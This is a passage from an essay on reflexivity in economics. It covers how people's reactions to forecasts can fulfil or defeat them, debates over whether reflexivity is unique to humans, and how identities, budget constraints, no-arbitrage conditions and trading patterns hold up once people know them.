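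Adding people's reaction therefore works if the theory includes what they know and they have no reason to change their behaviour again once they learn the enlarged theory. Economists must also be able to determine s, which is much easier in a laboratory than in a stock market.

A forecast made by computer simulation must also hold after people learn of it. Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, rejects several arguments that some social patterns are unpredictable in principle. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which people move only if too many of their neighbours belong to another group. Even if people would accept up to 70 per cent of their neighbours being from another group, the city ends up divided into separate neighbourhoods. Nobody can deduce this pattern from people's preferences, but a computer can predict it by simulating the moves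 faster than real people make them. But if residents read the forecast, some may leave earlier. The modeller then has to simulate how residents react to the forecast, and look for a forecast that still comes true.

The regress has no end when people are trying to prove the theory wrong, and the method fails when they react by inventing something. Popper's argument applies most strongly to such inventions. To include British banks' reaction to the corset, an economist would have had to foresee how they would use bills to get round it. An economist can assume that people will look for a way round a costly rule, but cannot infer from this which way they will find or how much business will go through it.

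### Testing a theory that people believe

Reflexivity can also mislead economists about which theories are true. As in Kopec's bank-run example, a prediction can come true because people believe it, even if the theory behind it is worthless. Suppose a government's debt equals its national income, and it can spare 4 per cent of that income each year for interest, so it can pay a rate of 3 per cent. An economist with a mistaken theory predicts that rising pension costs will force it to default. Lenders believe the prediction and demand 9 per cent, which the government cannot pay, so it defaults.

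The steps leading up to the default can show that the theory was wrong about the cause, for example if pension costs hardly rose and interest costs tripled.

A true theory can also appear false. McDonough suggests that Karl Marx helped to defeat his own prediction of socialist revolution, because capitalists could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and correct them. This is possible, but it is also a convenient excuse for a failed theory. Harel requires a self-defeating theory to have an earlier record of success. Marx had no record of correctly predicting revolutions in advanced capitalist countries, so the failure of his prediction is no evidence that the theory was once right. A commentary in Mises Wire mentions another defence, that Marx described tendencies and not inevitable events. Claims about tendencies must meet Hausman's conditions, or no outcome could count against them.

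Soros raises a further problem with repeating a test. Researchers have to recreate its conditions, and it is unclear whether these include people's thoughts. If they do, researchers can only infer those thoughts from what people say and do. If they don't, the same conditions can produce different results.

Experiments can partly solve this by changing beliefs at random. Suppose economists could publish a wheat forecast of 6 in some isolated markets and 10 in others, chosen at random. If prices then averaged 9 in the first group and 7 in the second, the economists would have measured the slope of the reaction function, −0.5, without needing to know what growers believed. But real wheat markets are not isolated, and growers would soon stop believing forecasts that varied at random. The method works better for surveys, like the one that gave randomly chosen American households different information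 about inflation.

### Whether only people are affected

In 1956 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued that reflexivity is not unique to human affairs. He gave the example of a computer that predicts a missile will miss its target and sends it new instructions, so that the missile hits. Grünbaum saw no difference in principle between this case and that of the wheat growers. Buck replied that the missile follows instructions, whereas growers act on beliefs. Grünbaum answered that he had been criticising Merton's account, not Buck's, and Buck concluded that they were engaged in "a polite exercise of talking past each other".

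Harel points out that their dispute was largely about definitions. He argues that reflexivity needs agents who react to beliefs in order to reach their goals. He thinks humans are the only such agents known today, but animals, aliens, robots or advanced AI systems could also qualify.

Beinhocker counts more kinds of system as reflexive. He places systems on a spectrum of complexity, from a ball rolling down a slope to a human economy. A system is reflexive if it contains agents that have goals, sense their surroundings, act on them, and revise their internal model of how actions lead to results. The surroundings must also be complex. A bacterium swimming towards sugar and a market of trading programs both qualify, but a thermostat does not, because its rule is fixed.

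Beinhocker's definition suits the study of adaptation, but it groups together systems that differ in whether anything in them can use a theory about the system. This is the difference that matters for economic laws. A bacterium can adjust to its surroundings but cannot learn a biologist's theory about bacteria. A trading program can buy shares because of a published anomaly, and its purchases move the price whether or not it has beliefs.

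Harel also counts the physicist's theory in the asteroid example as self-defeating. This seems too broad, because the laws of motion would still hold after the forecast failed, and the engineers would have relied on them to deflect the asteroid. In economics, people's decisions are often part of the regularity, so their reaction to a forecast can break the regularity as well as the forecast.

### How candidate laws fare when people know them

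Economists use the word "law" for several kinds of relationship, which differ greatly in how well they survive being known:

| Relationship | Example | Effect of people knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting identity | Total sales equal total purchases | None |
| Budget constraint | Households cannot spend more than their income, savings and loans | None, though people may find new ways to borrow |
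| Demand response | People buy less of a good when its price rises | Usually small |
| No-arbitrage condition | Assets with identical payments have the same price | Traders enforce it |
| Estimated macroeconomic relationship | The Phillips curve | It may shift, but it can also shift without anyone knowing it |
| Trading pattern | Recent winners outperform recent losers | It usually weakens |

Accounting identities remain true whatever people learn about them because they are true by definition, but this also limits what they can predict. For example, total spending in a year equals the amount of money multiplied by its velocity, the number of times it changes hands that year. If there is 100 of money and spending is 500, velocity is 5. If money grows to 120, spending could rise to 600 with velocity unchanged, or stay at 500 with velocity down to about 4.17. The identity holds either way.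 Economists can use it to forecast spending only if they assume that velocity will behave predictably, and people can make that assumption false by changing how quickly they spend.

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that budget constraints lead people, on average, to buy less of a good when its price rises, even if they choose at random. Suppose shoppers each have 100 to spend and divide it at random between bread and cheese, which both cost 1. On average they buy 50 loaves. If the price of bread rises to 2, they can afford at most 50 loaves, and on average they buy 25. This response does not depend on what shoppers believe, so learning about it does not let them avoid it.

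Actual demand responses are less reliable, because people also infer things from prices. Drivers may fill their tanks when petrol rises today if they expect it to rise again tomorrow, and buyers in a housing boom may want houses more because prices are going up. These exceptions are most common for things people can store or resell. For bread or haircuts, the direction of the response is about as dependable as anything in economics, though its size varies with income and the alternatives available.

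No-arbitrage conditions can be exact as well as robust. If a share costs 100 and pays no dividend, and the interest rate is zero, a one-year call and a one-year put with a strike of 100 must cost the same. Suppose the call costs 7.97 and the put 9. A trader sells the put, buys the call and sells the share short, which brings in 101.03. A year later, the trader buys a share for 100, through the call if the price is above 100 or through the put if it is below, and returns it to the lender. The profit is 1.03 at any share price. Unlike the Black-Scholes formula, this reasoning does not depend on assumptions about how the share price moves, so the 1987 crash gave traders no reason to abandon it.

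Even these conditions hold only when traders can borrow. Covered interest parity, the condition that borrowing dollars directly should cost the same as borrowing another currency and swapping it into dollars, held closely until the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Afterwards the two costs differed for years, even though every currency trader knew of the condition. This was probably because banks could no longer expand their borrowing so cheaply. In Cartwright's terms, the crisis had damaged the machine that produced the regularity.

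Estimated macroeconomic relationships, such as British money demand, can break even if nobody outside the central bank has heard of them. But a trading pattern might last much longer if nobody published it. Traders weaken the pattern by taking the profit it offers. The same motive leads traders to enforce a no-arbitrage condition, which describes prices once that profit has gone.
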